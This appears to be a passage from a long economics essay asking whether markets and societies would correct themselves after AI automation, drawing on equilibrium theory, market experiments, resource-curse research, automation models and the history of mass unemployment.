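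A small example shows that the arithmetic works. Suppose an economy makes one good, which people can consume or use as a machine. Each year 100 machines make 30 new units without labour, and a tenth of the machines wear out. People start by consuming 18 units, and their consumption then falls by 10% a year. Owners turn the remaining units into machines.

| Year | Machines | Output | People's consumption | Consumption as a share of output |
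|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 5 | 135 | 40 | 10.6 | 26% |
| 10 | 269 | 81 | 6.3 | 8% |

Output nearly triples while people lose two-thirds of what they had, and nothing goes unsold in any year.

Rosa Luxemburg ridiculed this kind of proof in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). She wrote that such growth can go on for as long as "ink and paper do not run out", but that Tugan-Baranovsky never asked whether real capitalists would behave as they do in his diagram. She also drew on the Marxist Karl Kautsky, who pointed out that hundreds of businesses may now help make one shirt, from the cotton to the railway trucks. Most of them sell to other businesses, but they all depend on somebody wanting the shirt. Mainwaring argues in *Tugan's "Bubble"* that Marxists criticised the idea of machines built only to make more machines without properly refuting it.

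In *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (2025), Ralph Mao suggests that such growth has always stopped because investment ends when it no longer earns a return, and until now the return has depended on people. Cars, for example, raised productivity elsewhere by letting people move around. The Soviet Union and China grew fast for a time on investment and state spending, then ran into trouble. If AI could make inventions and spread them through the economy, he thinks companies could go on investing profitably and selling to one another while the consumer market shrank in importance. He would treat high unemployment and low inflation during strong growth, along with a falling share of household consumption, as warning signs.

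Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, add that workers' savings help finance new machines. Very fast automation could therefore undermine itself by cutting wages, and with them the savings that finance it. This negative feedback loop ends at what they call breakaway, when savings from capital and AI income can pay for further automation.

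Suppose the investment programme needs 20 a year. In an economy with an output of 100, workers earn 60 and save a tenth of it, while owners earn 40 and save 35%. Together they save exactly 20, of which owners provide 14. Automation then shifts income to owners so sharply that output falls to 90, with 25 going to workers and 65 to owners. Owners now save almost 23, so they can fund the programme without workers' savings even though the economy has shrunk. In the model, workers may do well or badly after breakaway, depending partly on how easily AI can replace them. The model describes a possibility and doesn't estimate when an actual economy would reach it.

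Even if AI agents do the buying, someone must want the final result. In *When AIs become consumers* (2025), Douglas Rushkoff imagines AI agents that earn money and spend it on energy, memory and computing power. But if an agent buys computing power to do a job for a company, the purchase is a cost of that job, and the company must have a reason to want the job done. The reason could be an owner's wish for a bigger fortune or a colony on Mars, a state's wish for weapons, or an AI's own goals, if it has any. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent around 40% of its GDP on defence. Household consumption in China has been near 40% of GDP for most of the past two decades, far below the American level, and the economy grew quickly for much of that time. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes the extreme case, an economy whose activity no longer has any connection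 with humans.

Malandrakis calls the comforting argument "ad economicum" and points out that it assumes a collapse would hurt the owners. Once they have machines that can make whatever they want, they may not care whether the rest of the economy survives. His example of an economy without people is weaker. Shell companies with no staff or products do move billions through offshore accounts, but that doesn't show an economy could grow food or build houses without people.

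So an economy needs buyers, but most people need not be among them. A fall in workers' spending could still cause a severe slump before investment or state spending replaced it. Even a smooth adjustment would not show that people had enough to live on. During the Bengal famine of 1943, rice was still bought and sold while two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that the food supply was only about 5% below its recent average, and blamed much of the disaster on prices that had risen far faster than rural wages. Other scholars think he underestimated the shortage. Either way, a market can balance supply with demand while people who can't pay for food go hungry.

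### What happened in oil states

Some governments already depend on income that their citizens do little to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states because they collect rents, or unearned income, from oil or minerals. The "resource curse" is the claim that such wealth tends to make governments worse, partly because a ruler who doesn't need taxes has less reason to bargain with taxpayers.

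Researchers have published hundreds of studies of this claim since 2001, according to the political scientist Michael Ross in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015). His 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last, increases some types of corruption, and can make armed conflict more likely in poorer countries.

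Cause and effect are hard to separate, because researchers often measure dependence by oil's share of the economy. If a country earns 10 from oil and 90 from everything else, oil's share is 10%. If a civil war cuts the rest to 30, oil's share rises to 25%, though the country has no more oil. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) reports that Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte think conflict and poor institutions often lead to dependence. They found that countries with abundant resources had better institutions and faster growth.

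Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used records back to 1800 to compare countries with their own past, and found no general tendency for oil to block democracy. In *The big oil change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and concluded that this might be right for the years before the 1970s, but that oil had markedly hindered democracy since about 1980. In between, governments in developing countries had taken control of oil income that once went largely to foreign companies. This fits the theory, since oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money.

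The most direct evidence comes from countries whose oil began to run out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, found that 33 of 36 countries were more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. Democracy was also spreading in many other places during those decades, so the comparison with other countries is more informative. After 15 years, the former oil producers had gained an average of 9 percentage points relative to the rest, and the larger producers about 20. Governments seem to have become more responsive when rulers needed their people again.

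### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could put rich countries in the position of oil states. In their view, governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. If AI earned the money, schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Company taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets around 75% from oil.

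Oil states have differed widely from one another, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had slightly over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both kept one ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Rudolf Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers share oil wealth when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion.

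Norway shared its oil wealth without any such threat. Its national fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

This matters for the comparison with AI because the evidence for the resource curse is mainly about dictatorships that last. The evidence that new wealth can turn an established democracy into a dictatorship is much weaker, though Venezuela may be an example. As an established democracy, the United States looks more like Norway than like Equatorial Guinea, but China does not.

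Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. A sensible ruler of an oil state has a reason to educate people for other work, because oil runs out, but AI won't. An oil state also needs human soldiers, while drones and surveillance could protect a government that had none. If they are right, the threat that helped Omanis would disappear, and people would have to rely on institutions strong enough to resist the new incentives.

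### People who do not work

Rich countries already support many people who produce nothing for sale. Fewer than half of Americans have a job, and OECD countries, most of them rich, spend about a fifth of their GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes. If states cared only about useful people, they would have little reason to support the retired.

Defenders of the disempowerment argument can reply that children will work later, that pensioners worked earlier, and that today's workers vote for pensions because they expect to need them. But pensioners also vote, and Campbell found that older Americans used their influence to protect Social Security. If AI took most jobs, people without work would be a majority of voters, and they could defend their benefits in the same way as long as officials and soldiers respected elections.

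People with severe lifelong disabilities are a harder test, because many of them will never work and some can't vote. Rich democracies still support them, though often badly, because their families and many strangers care about them. That care has failed before. Starting in 1940, Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in gas chambers, calling them a burden on the nation. Relatives protested, and in August 1941 Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from the pulpit. Hitler halted the gassings later that month, probably because he feared losing public support during the war. Doctors kept killing patients more quietly, by starvation and drug overdoses.

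## Whether markets reach the balance that theory says exists

Most people who expect displaced workers to find new jobs are counting on markets to settle into a new balance. Economists have proved that such a balance exists, but it is much harder to show that prices will reach it.

### A balance without a route to it

In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, an economy with any number of households, firms and goods has at least one set of prices that balances all its markets at once. At those prices, each household buys what it most prefers among the things it can afford, each firm follows its most profitable plan, and all these plans can be carried out together.

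The theorem's conditions are strict. For example, firms must gain nothing from size, and people must be able to trade today in goods for any future date. Every household must also own something that others will pay for. One version of the theorem requires each household to be able to supply some useful kind of labour, so it doesn't cover people who own nothing and whose work a machine can do at almost no cost.

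The proof also does not show how a market would reach the balance. If someone drops a map of France on a floor in Paris, one point on the map must lie exactly above the place it represents. A mathematician can be sure of this without knowing where the point is. Arrow and Debreu relied on a theorem of the same kind.

The French economist Léon Walras had suggested in the 1870s how markets might reach this balance. An imaginary auctioneer calls out prices, raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and lets people trade only once every market clears. By 1959 Arrow and others had shown that this process works if a rise in the price of any good increases demand for all the others, as when more expensive coffee leads people to buy more tea. This condition does not always hold, because a rise in the price of petrol makes people buy fewer cars.

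*Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gave the first examples in which the process fails. The simplest has three people and three goods, which *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium* (Goeree and Lindsay, 2016) presents as fruit. Ann owns an apple and wants apples and bananas only in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. Bob owns a banana and wants bananas and coconuts, and Cat owns a coconut and wants coconuts and apples. If all three goods cost the same, each person sells half of what they own and every market clears.

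Suppose apples cost twice as much as the other two. Ann is richer and tries to buy more bananas, so their price rises. Cat has to offer more coconuts to get any apples, so the price of coconuts falls. But the apple market happens to clear, so the price of apples, the only one out of line, doesn't fall at first. As bananas get more expensive, Ann has to sell more of her apple to pay for them, and the price of apples finally falls. By then bananas are the most expensive good, and later coconuts will be, with the high price passing from one good to the next forever.

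Herbert Scarf proved that these prices never reach balance. He scaled them so that their squares add up to 3, a total that the auctioneer's changes do not alter. He then showed that the product of the three prices also stays constant. At balance each price is 1, so the product is 1. If apples start at twice the price of each of the other goods, the scaled prices are about 1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. Their product is about 0.71 and stays there, so it never reaches 1.

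These three people have peculiar tastes, but Scarf also built examples with more ordinary tastes and concluded that instability was "a relatively common phenomenon". He suggested that real markets might be unstable too, that real prices might adjust by some other rule, or that people's tastes might be more alike than in his examples.

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu made it harder to dismiss Scarf's examples as oddities. They showed that economists who know only that each person chooses sensibly can infer almost nothing about total demand beyond two facts. Doubling all prices, including wages, changes nobody's purchases, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. Leaving aside prices close to zero, one can construct an economy of sensible people that produces nearly any pattern of price movements. This is possible because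 a price change makes some people richer and others poorer, and the effect on demand depends on who they are. Actual markets may still reach balance, but economists need evidence about tastes and incomes to show it.

### People trading in Scarf's economy

In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004) had people trade in Scarf's economy for real money. Plott (2001) describes the design in detail in *Equilibrium, Equilibration, Information and Multiple Markets*. Fifteen traders, five of each of three types, traded two goods for cash. One type earned 40 cents for every 10 units of the first good held together with 400 units of cash, and nothing for the second good. Traders could post an offer or accept someone else's at any moment, as on a stock exchange. They got their original holdings back at the start of each trading day, and nobody knew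 what the others wanted. The markets would balance at a price of 40 for the first good and 20 for the second.

The experimenters varied who owned what at the start. If each trader began with the good that was useless to them, Scarf's mathematics predicted that prices would settle, and they did. In one run that Charles Plott reports, prices had almost exactly reached 40 and 20 by the fourth day. If each trader began with one of the two goods they wanted, the mathematics predicted that prices would circle in a particular direction, and average prices did. The tastes, the total amount of each good and the balancing prices were the same in both cases, so the starting distribution of property decided whether the market reached its balance.

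Goeree and Lindsay repeated the circling version with six new groups of fifteen. Average prices were not close to balance on any of the 42 closing days, and they circled in the predicted direction in 79 of 85 cases. Together, the traders earned only 77% of what they could have. One type of trader took 51% of those earnings and another about 20%, although equal shares were possible.

Gillen, Hirota and colleagues (2018), in *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments*, chose tastes and holdings for which the theory predicts that prices will spiral away from balance. Over six sessions, the average distance between actual and balancing prices roughly doubled, from about 18 to about 37. Traders left roughly a quarter of the possible gains unrealized, and not for lack of time, since in most periods nobody traded in the last minute.

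### Evidence that markets do converge

In 1962 Vernon Smith reported experiments in which small groups of students traded a single good, each knowing only their own price limit. Within a few rounds, prices usually moved close to the level at which supply equals demand. Many later experiments had the same result. *Randomized Double Auctions* (Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts, 2020) describes convergence in such markets as robust, even when supply and demand change in regular cycles.

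Plott cites experiments on up to nineteen connected markets, and one with more than 90 traders in which prices followed the balance when the experimenters moved it. He points out that markets converge in a wider range of cases than theory can guarantee. In 2001 he suspected that Scarf's circles were slowly spiralling inwards, though he later co-wrote the paper that found outward spirals in more extreme conditions.

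Instability also depends on the rules of trade. *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* shows that the same balance can be stable under one rule for changing prices and unstable under another. Jacob Goeree and Luke Lindsay built a market in which traders submit a schedule of what they would buy at different prices, and a computer finds the prices that clear every market. With the same tastes and holdings that had sent prices in circles, this market settled near balance and traders earned 95% of the possible gains. But someone had to design the market and run the computer, so the system was hardly correcting itself.

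The evidence for convergence is strong for a single good and fairly encouraging for several connected goods. But none of these experiments includes jobs or debts. The experimenters restore the traders' holdings before each trading day, so a bad day can't bankrupt anyone or drive away their customers.

### How falling prices can deepen a slump

When one good is in surplus, its price falls and people buy more of it, but falling prices across a general surplus also change what people earn and owe.

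The American economist Irving Fisher wrote in 1933 that "the more the debtors pay, the more they owe." People who owe too much sell things in a hurry to repay. If many do so at once, prices fall, and each remaining dollar of debt becomes harder to earn. Fisher estimated that Americans had cut their debts by about 20% between 1929 and early 1933, while the buying power of a dollar had risen by about 75%. Measured in goods, their debts had therefore grown by about 40% (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40).

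Fisher thought this process would eventually correct itself, once nearly everyone had gone bankrupt. He called this "natural" way out needless and cruel, and urged the government to push prices back up rather than wait.

One objection is that when prices fall, lenders gain what borrowers lose. But lenders are usually richer and spend less of any extra dollar, and a borrower who goes bankrupt pays them nothing. Another objection is historical. Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe studied 17 countries over more than a century and found that, outside the Great Depression, 65 of 73 periods of falling prices involved no depression. Prices can fall because production gets cheaper, which is mostly good for people, or because spending collapses. AI could cause the first kind of fall, but a laid-off worker with a mortgage would still owe the same number of dollars.

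Keynes also argued in his *General Theory* (1936) that a single firm can cut wages to lower its costs with little effect on its customers' incomes, but if all firms cut wages, they cut their customers' incomes too. Suppose an economy's sales of 100 pay 60 in wages and 40 in profits, and wages fall by 10%, or 6. If competition then lowers prices by 10% as well, labour is no cheaper relative to the goods it makes, so firms have little reason to hire. If prices don't change, profits rise by 6, and sales stay at 100 only if owners spend all of the extra 6.

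Keynes accepted that wage cuts could raise employment indirectly. When prices and wages are lower, people need less cash for shopping, so they lend more of it and interest rates fall. But he thought a central bank could get the same result more easily by creating money. He also worried that people who expected further cuts would put off spending.

In 1943 Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist who defended the classical view, made an argument that seemed to guarantee full employment if prices fell far enough. Falling prices increase the buying power of the money people already hold, so at some price level they will feel rich enough to spend what full employment requires. Economists call this the Pigou effect.

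The Polish economist Michał Kalecki replied that it applies to only a small part of people's money. Most bank deposits correspond to loans, so depositors gain what borrowers lose. The rest is mainly cash and other claims on the state.

Suppose such money equals 20% of a year's national income, and people spend 5 cents more a year for each extra dollar of wealth. To close a spending gap of 5% of income, their wealth must rise by a full year's income. The buying power of this money would have to rise from 20% to 120% of a year's income, so prices would have to fall by five-sixths, which would multiply the real burden of every debt by six. If people also counted government bonds worth a year's income as wealth, prices would have to fall by only about 45%, but that would still bankrupt many borrowers.

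Pigou, like Arrow and Debreu, showed that a balance exists, while Fisher described what would happen as an economy moved toward it. Pigou later treated the Pigou effect as an academic exercise with little chance of mattering in practice.

### Leijonhufvud's corridor

Axel Leijonhufvud proposed a middle position in 1973. He accepted that economies usually recover from small shocks, but argued that large ones set off the vicious circles Fisher and Keynes described. He called the range of shocks an economy can absorb its "corridor". The corridor's width depends largely on savings.

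A household spends $2,700 a month and has $6,000 in the bank. If its earner loses her job and receives $1,200 a month in benefits, the household can keep spending as before for four months by drawing $1,500 a month from its savings. If she finds work within that time, the shops it buys from lose no sales. Without savings, the household would have to cut its spending by more than half at once, which would reduce the income of the people who sell to it.

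Once enough households and firms have used up their reserves, spending depends on current income, and each loss of income causes another. Markets then stop reflecting what people want. An unemployed baker would buy shoes if the shoemaker bought his bread, and the shoemaker would buy bread if she could sell her shoes. But neither has the money to buy first, so no firm has a reason to hire.

This account explains how the same economy can recover smoothly from one shock and collapse after another. It also implies that a second shock soon after the first is more dangerous, because people have not had time to rebuild their savings. The corridor may be narrow for many families. In a 2024 Federal Reserve survey, 37% of American adults said they could not cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash or its equivalent.

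The theory is hard to test, because nobody knows in advance where the corridor ends. Someone can always say afterwards that an economy that recovered was inside it and one that collapsed was outside. Savings also only help people through temporary losses. If AI permanently lowered what a person could earn, her four months of savings would only give her time to look for a new source of income.

### Why firms that foresee the slump still cause it

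Under all these accounts, firms might still foresee that mass layoffs would ruin everybody's sales, and hold back. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition makes holding back irrational for each firm.

Their model has several identical firms in one industry. Suppose a worker costs 1 and an AI that does the same job costs 0.30, so replacing her saves 0.70. She recovers 30% of her income elsewhere and so loses 0.70. She used to spend half her income on the industry's products, so its sales fall by 0.35. If there are ten firms, the one that dismissed her loses only a tenth of that, or 0.035, and its rivals lose the rest. By replacing her, the firm saves 0.70 and loses 0.035, whether or not its rivals lay people off.

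What limits automation in the model is that some jobs are harder to automate than others. The first costs nothing extra to convert, and the extra cost rises steadily to 1 for the last. Each firm automates until the extra cost uses up its remaining gain, which for ten firms happens at 0.70 − 0.035 = 66.5% of jobs. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%. Applying the model's formulas to other numbers of firms gives these results, where 100 is the original wage bill:

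| Who decides | Jobs automated | Gain in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms together, or a monopoly | 35% | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| Two competing firms | 52.5% | 4.6 | 63.3 |
| Ten competing firms | 66.5% | 1.2 | 53.5 |
| Very many firms | 70% | 0 | 51.0 |

With very many firms, workers lose nearly half their income to automation and owners gain nothing from it. If the AI cost 0.75 and every job were equally easy to automate, two firms would each replace all their staff, saving 0.25 per job but losing 0.35 per job in sales. Both would end up poorer than if neither had automated. An agreement to limit automation would not last, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

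Even in the first row, where the firms cooperate perfectly, workers lose about a quarter of their income. That row shows only what is best for profits.

The result depends largely on two assumptions. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and there is a fixed number of tasks, each yielding one unit of output whether a person or an AI does it. The industry therefore makes and sells exactly as much as before, but at a lower price. In Imas's model, by contrast, output falls by nearly half. Here, firms and workers receive less money, and the calculation does not count cheaper products as a benefit.

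Falk and Tsoukalas relax the first assumption and find that it matters less than one might expect. If owners spent half of their profits in the industry, their formula implies that ten firms would still automate about 64% of jobs, because each firm would still ignore most of the harm to its rivals. They also consider the case where AI produces more than a person does. Each firm then automates further to take customers from the others, but no firm gains any because they all do the same.

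Falling wages reduce automation but may not help workers, which is a version of Keynes's objection to wage cuts. If the wage dropped from 1 to 0.60 in the same example, ten firms would automate about 28% of jobs instead of 66.5%. But workers' total income would be about 48, compared with 53.5 at the original wage.

The result depends most on how much income displaced workers recover. If they found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, the firms' separate decisions would match their joint optimum, and if the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas expect displaced workers to recover less than they lose, because studies of past layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings. But their model has no process that creates new work. It takes as given the share of income recovered, which is what defenders and critics of markets disagree about.

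The two economists say that looking at a single industry understates the problem, since laid-off workers buy less from every industry. But it could also overstate the problem, because in a whole economy the owners' money may pay for yachts, houses or data centres.

If the model is right, the correction has to come from outside the market. A tax of 0.315 on each automated job would make each of the ten firms bear the full loss of sales that its automation causes, and would bring automation back to 35%. Neither a universal basic income, which would support workers, nor a tax on profits would change the firms' incentives. Falk and Tsoukalas admit that a country imposing the tax alone might drive automation abroad. They also say that layoffs are not yet large enough for their effect to show. If it did show, profits would fall across a competitive industry while firms cut staff.

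### Two outcomes that can both last

In the layoff trap, a firm does best by automating, no matter what it expects other firms to do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the outcome does depend on expectations. Its title refers to an older theory about poor countries, in which a factory may fail if built alone but succeed if many open at once, because each factory's workers buy the others' products.

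Soumen Banerjee and Jianguo Wang consider a region's law offices, design studios and similar firms, all of which already use AI. A firm that keeps a full team of specialists to work with the AI earns a better margin on each sale but has to pay salaries even when business is slow. The firm can instead let the AI do much of the work and pay an outside supplier for each job. Salaries are mostly spent locally, while the supplier's fees leave the region.

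An invented example shows how keeping a full team and automating can each sustain itself. Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI and spends $40 on salaries, while an automated firm keeps 50 cents and spends $20. If all firms keep their teams, local spending gives each of them $100 in sales. If all automate, each firm's sales fall to $60.

| What the other firms do | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
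|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams (sales of 100) | 35 | 30 |
| Automate (sales of 60) | 5 | 10 |

Each firm does best by copying the others. All of them earn more if they all keep their teams, but once the region has automated, a firm that rebuilds its team alone cuts its profit in half. Both outcomes are stable, but automation is worse for everybody in the region.

When firms reorganise at different times, each has to guess what the others will do next. Banerjee and Wang show that from the same starting point, firms rebuild their teams if they expect sales to recover and automate if they expect sales to shrink. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling. Falling wages make teams cheaper but also reduce local spending. They narrow the range of conditions in which both outcomes are possible, but do not eliminate it if a small fall in wages makes many people stop working.

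The two papers recommend different policies. In the layoff trap, a tax must continue as long as displaced workers have not recovered their income. In the reverse big push, a temporary payment from automated firms to firms that keep their teams could be enough, because full employment sustains itself once it returns.

One laboratory experiment gives some reason for caution about temporary measures. Plott set up a market with two stable prices and an unstable price between them. When he imposed a price ceiling just below the unstable price, prices fell well below it to the lower stable price, but they jumped back up when he removed the ceiling.

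Banerjee and Wang's hopeful outcome also requires that people working with AI earn a better margin than AI with fewer people. If AI became good enough that clients stopped paying extra for the team, no forecast would bring the jobs back. Their region is small, so money paid to the AI supplier leaves it, whereas in the world as a whole, somebody receives that money and may spend it.

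## How long mass unemployment has lasted

Governments have counted the unemployed for about a century, so mass unemployment is a well-documented test of the claim that social systems correct themselves. But an unemployment rate includes as unemployed only people who are looking for work that month. It can fall because the people who lost their jobs found new ones, or because they retired or stopped looking while younger people found work. A country's unemployment rate can therefore return to its earlier level even if many of the people who lost their jobs never find another.

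### Britain between the wars

In 1923 Keynes complained of economists who could only promise that "when the storm is long past the ocean is flat again". More than a tenth of Britain's insured workers were then unemployed. Their unemployment rate was at least 10% in every year but one until the Second World War, averaging about 14% and peaking at 22% in 1932. The insurance scheme left out farm workers, domestic servants and others who seldom lost their jobs. The economic historian Charles Feinstein's estimates for the whole workforce are nearly a third lower, with a peak of about 16%.

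In 1925 Winston Churchill, as Chancellor, returned the pound to gold at its pre-war value, which Keynes thought made British goods about 10% too expensive. Officials expected wages and other costs to fall to correct this. Mine owners demanded pay cuts, the miners refused, and the dispute led to the General Strike of 1926. The miners lost, but average national money wages hardly changed over the next three years. When the Liberals proposed public works in 1929, Churchill cited the Treasury's view that state borrowing could create "very little additional employment".

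A run on the pound forced Britain off the gold standard in September 1931, and the pound lost more than a quarter of its value by December. The Bank of England cut its interest rate to 2% the following June, and builders were soon putting up more than 300,000 houses a year. The recovery was strong, but at its peak in 1937 nearly 11% of insured workers were still unemployed. Rearmament and then the war reduced unemployment to well under 1% by 1943.

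Britain's recovery in the 1930s left many people out of work. In 1937 unemployment was about 6% in London and 22% in Wales, where coal and steel had lost their export markets. The share of unemployed people who had been out of work for more than a year rose from roughly one in twenty in 1929 to about one in four in 1936.

Daniel Benjamin and Levis Kochin argued in 1979 that the dole had kept unemployment high by making it bearable, and that without it the average rate would have been five to eight percentage points lower. Teenagers, who received much smaller benefits, did have low unemployment. Critics answered that the estimate depended heavily on a few unusual years, and that teenagers were also cheaper to hire. Even if the estimate were right, it would leave a substantial part of the unemployment unexplained. It would also not explain the jump of 11 points between 1929 and 1932, because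 benefits did not become generous enough in those years to cause it.

### The United States in the 1930s

American unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to between a fifth and a quarter of the workforce in 1933. How fast it fell afterwards depends on whether people on government relief projects, who built roads, schools and parks, count as unemployed. Stanley Lebergott, who compiled the standard unemployment series, counted them as unemployed because the ordinary economy had no job for them. Michael Darby objected in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* (1976) that they worked for wages like other government employees.

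| Year | Lebergott, % | Darby, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1933 | 24.9 | 20.6 |
| 1937 | 14.3 | 9.1 |
| 1938 | 19.0 | 12.5 |
| 1940 | 14.6 | 9.5 |

Darby's figures are the better guide to how many families had no wage, but Lebergott's are the better test of self-correction because they exclude some three million jobs that the government provided, not the market. In 1940, eleven years after the crash, unemployment was still about three times its 1929 level on Darby's count and more than four times on Lebergott's.

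Some prominent people had advised waiting. Herbert Hoover, the president at the time, wrote in his memoirs that the advice of his Treasury Secretary, Andrew Mellon, was "Liquidate labor, liquidate stocks, liquidate the farmers, liquidate real estate". Hoover says he rejected it, and nobody else recorded Mellon's words. The economist Joseph Schumpeter certainly held a milder version of this view. He wrote in 1934 that recovery "is sound only if it does come of itself".

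They had a recent precedent in the slump of 1920–21, when prices collapsed and unemployment rose to nearly 12%. By 1923 unemployment was below 3%, with little help from Washington beyond lower interest rates from 1921. Anyone who generalised from that episode would have expected the slump of 1929 to be over by about 1932. Instead prices fell by a quarter in four years, the real burden of debt grew as Fisher described, and thousands of banks failed. In Leijonhufvud's terms, the shock of 1929, unlike that of 1920, pushed the economy outside the corridor.

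Economists still disagree about what ended the Depression. Some think countries recovered by leaving the gold standard, because defending a currency's gold value required high interest rates and tight credit. In 1985, Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared ten European countries and found that those whose currencies had fallen furthest against gold had recovered most by 1935. Britain's industrial output was above its 1929 level by then, while output in France, which was still on gold, was about a quarter below.

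The United States left the gold standard in 1933 and soon raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35. Christina Romer showed in *What Ended the Great Depression?* (1992) that large amounts of gold then flowed into the country, partly because Europeans feared a war, and that the Treasury let it enlarge the money supply. Real interest rates fell, and people bought cars and houses again. She calculated that without this monetary expansion, output in 1937 would have been about 25% lower. The authorities then tightened monetary and fiscal policy, and unemployment jumped again in 1938.

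Others emphasise government spending. E. Cary Brown concluded in 1956 that deficits had failed to end the slump "not because it did not work, but because it was not tried". Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn attributed most of the recovery between 1939 and the attack on Pearl Harbor to government purchases, chiefly for defence. The monetary and spending explanations are more compatible than the disputes between their proponents suggest, since monetary expansion could have driven the partial recovery to 1937 and arms purchases the rest.

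Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian give the account most favourable to self-correction. They argued in 2004 that the New Deal blocked recovery by letting firms fix prices if they also raised wages, and that this explains about 60% of the shortfall in output after 1933. If they are right, the economy might have recovered several years sooner by itself. But their theory covers only the period from 1933, when unemployment had already been rising for more than three years.

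### Western Europe after the 1970s

From 1945 to 1970 Britain's unemployment rate never went above 3.3%. By 1986 it was around 12%, and the European Community's rate had doubled during the 1970s and then doubled again.

Experts had expected mass unemployment to be much shorter. In 1977 a panel reporting to the OECD, an economic organisation of rich countries, blamed the decade's troubles largely on "an unusual bunching of unfortunate disturbances". In 1980 Milton Friedman told a British parliamentary committee that bringing inflation down to single figures by 1982 would cause "only a modest reduction in output and employment". Inflation did reach single figures in 1982, but unemployment more than doubled and was still above 10% in 1987.

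Friedman's forecast followed from his theory of the natural rate, which holds that an economy has a normal level of unemployment, set by factors such as benefits and how well workers' skills match vacancies. In this theory, a squeeze on spending raises unemployment only until people adjust to lower inflation. Inflation should keep falling while unemployment is above normal. By the mid-1980s, European inflation had roughly levelled off with a tenth of the workforce unemployed, as if that had become the normal level.

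Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers proposed in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (1986) that the slump had raised the normal rate of unemployment. Hysteresis is a lasting effect of a temporary shock, as when an iron nail stays magnetic after the magnet is removed. Blanchard and Summers considered several ways this could happen in a job market, such as unemployed people losing their skills, but thought the most important was that only people with jobs negotiate wages.

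Suppose an industry employs 100 people, and their union asks for the highest wage at which all 100 will keep their jobs. Eight of them then lose their jobs in a recession. The next year the union has 92 members, and it asks for the highest wage at which firms will employ 92. The recession is over, but employment stays at 92. If the union counted each unemployed worker as a quarter of a member when it chose its wage, unemployment would fall by a quarter each year, from 8 to 6, then 4.5, then 3.4. If it counted them as full members, employment would return to 100 at once. So how long unemployment lasts after a recession depends on how much weight the union gives to the people who lost their jobs.

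Laurence Ball later found evidence for hysteresis by comparing countries. Unemployment rose more, and stayed higher, where governments had brought inflation down over many years, and it rose less where central banks eased policy soon after the recession of the early 1980s began. In 2015 Blanchard, Summers and Eugenio Cerutti examined 122 recessions in 23 rich countries. After about two-thirds of them, output stayed below its earlier trend, although some of those recessions may have been caused by a slowdown that was coming anyway.

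The rival explanation is that institutions raised unemployment. Stephen Nickell, Luca Nunziata and Wolfgang Ochel attributed about 55% of the rise in European unemployment between the 1960s and the early 1990s to changes in benefits, taxes, unions and employment law. But many of these institutions already existed in the 1960s, when unemployment was very low. Blanchard and Justin Wolfers therefore suggested in 2000 that shocks raised unemployment and institutions determined how long it stayed high.

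Later falls in unemployment are hard to reconcile with full hysteresis, in which nothing ever pulls unemployment back. Irish unemployment fell from about 17% in 1987 to 4% in 2001. German unemployment fell from over 11% in 2005 to about 3% in 2019, after cuts in benefits for the long-term unemployed and years of wage restraint. In *L'IA et l'emploi*, Verdugo reports that the European Union's rate in 2023 was the lowest since the series began, and that France's was the lowest since 1982. But France never returned to the rates of about 3% that it had before the first oil crisis, so someone who left school there in the late 1970s could have spent forty years working or looking for work without seeing unemployment that low again. Crédit Agricole (2026) reports that the French rate had risen back to 7.9% by the end of 2025.

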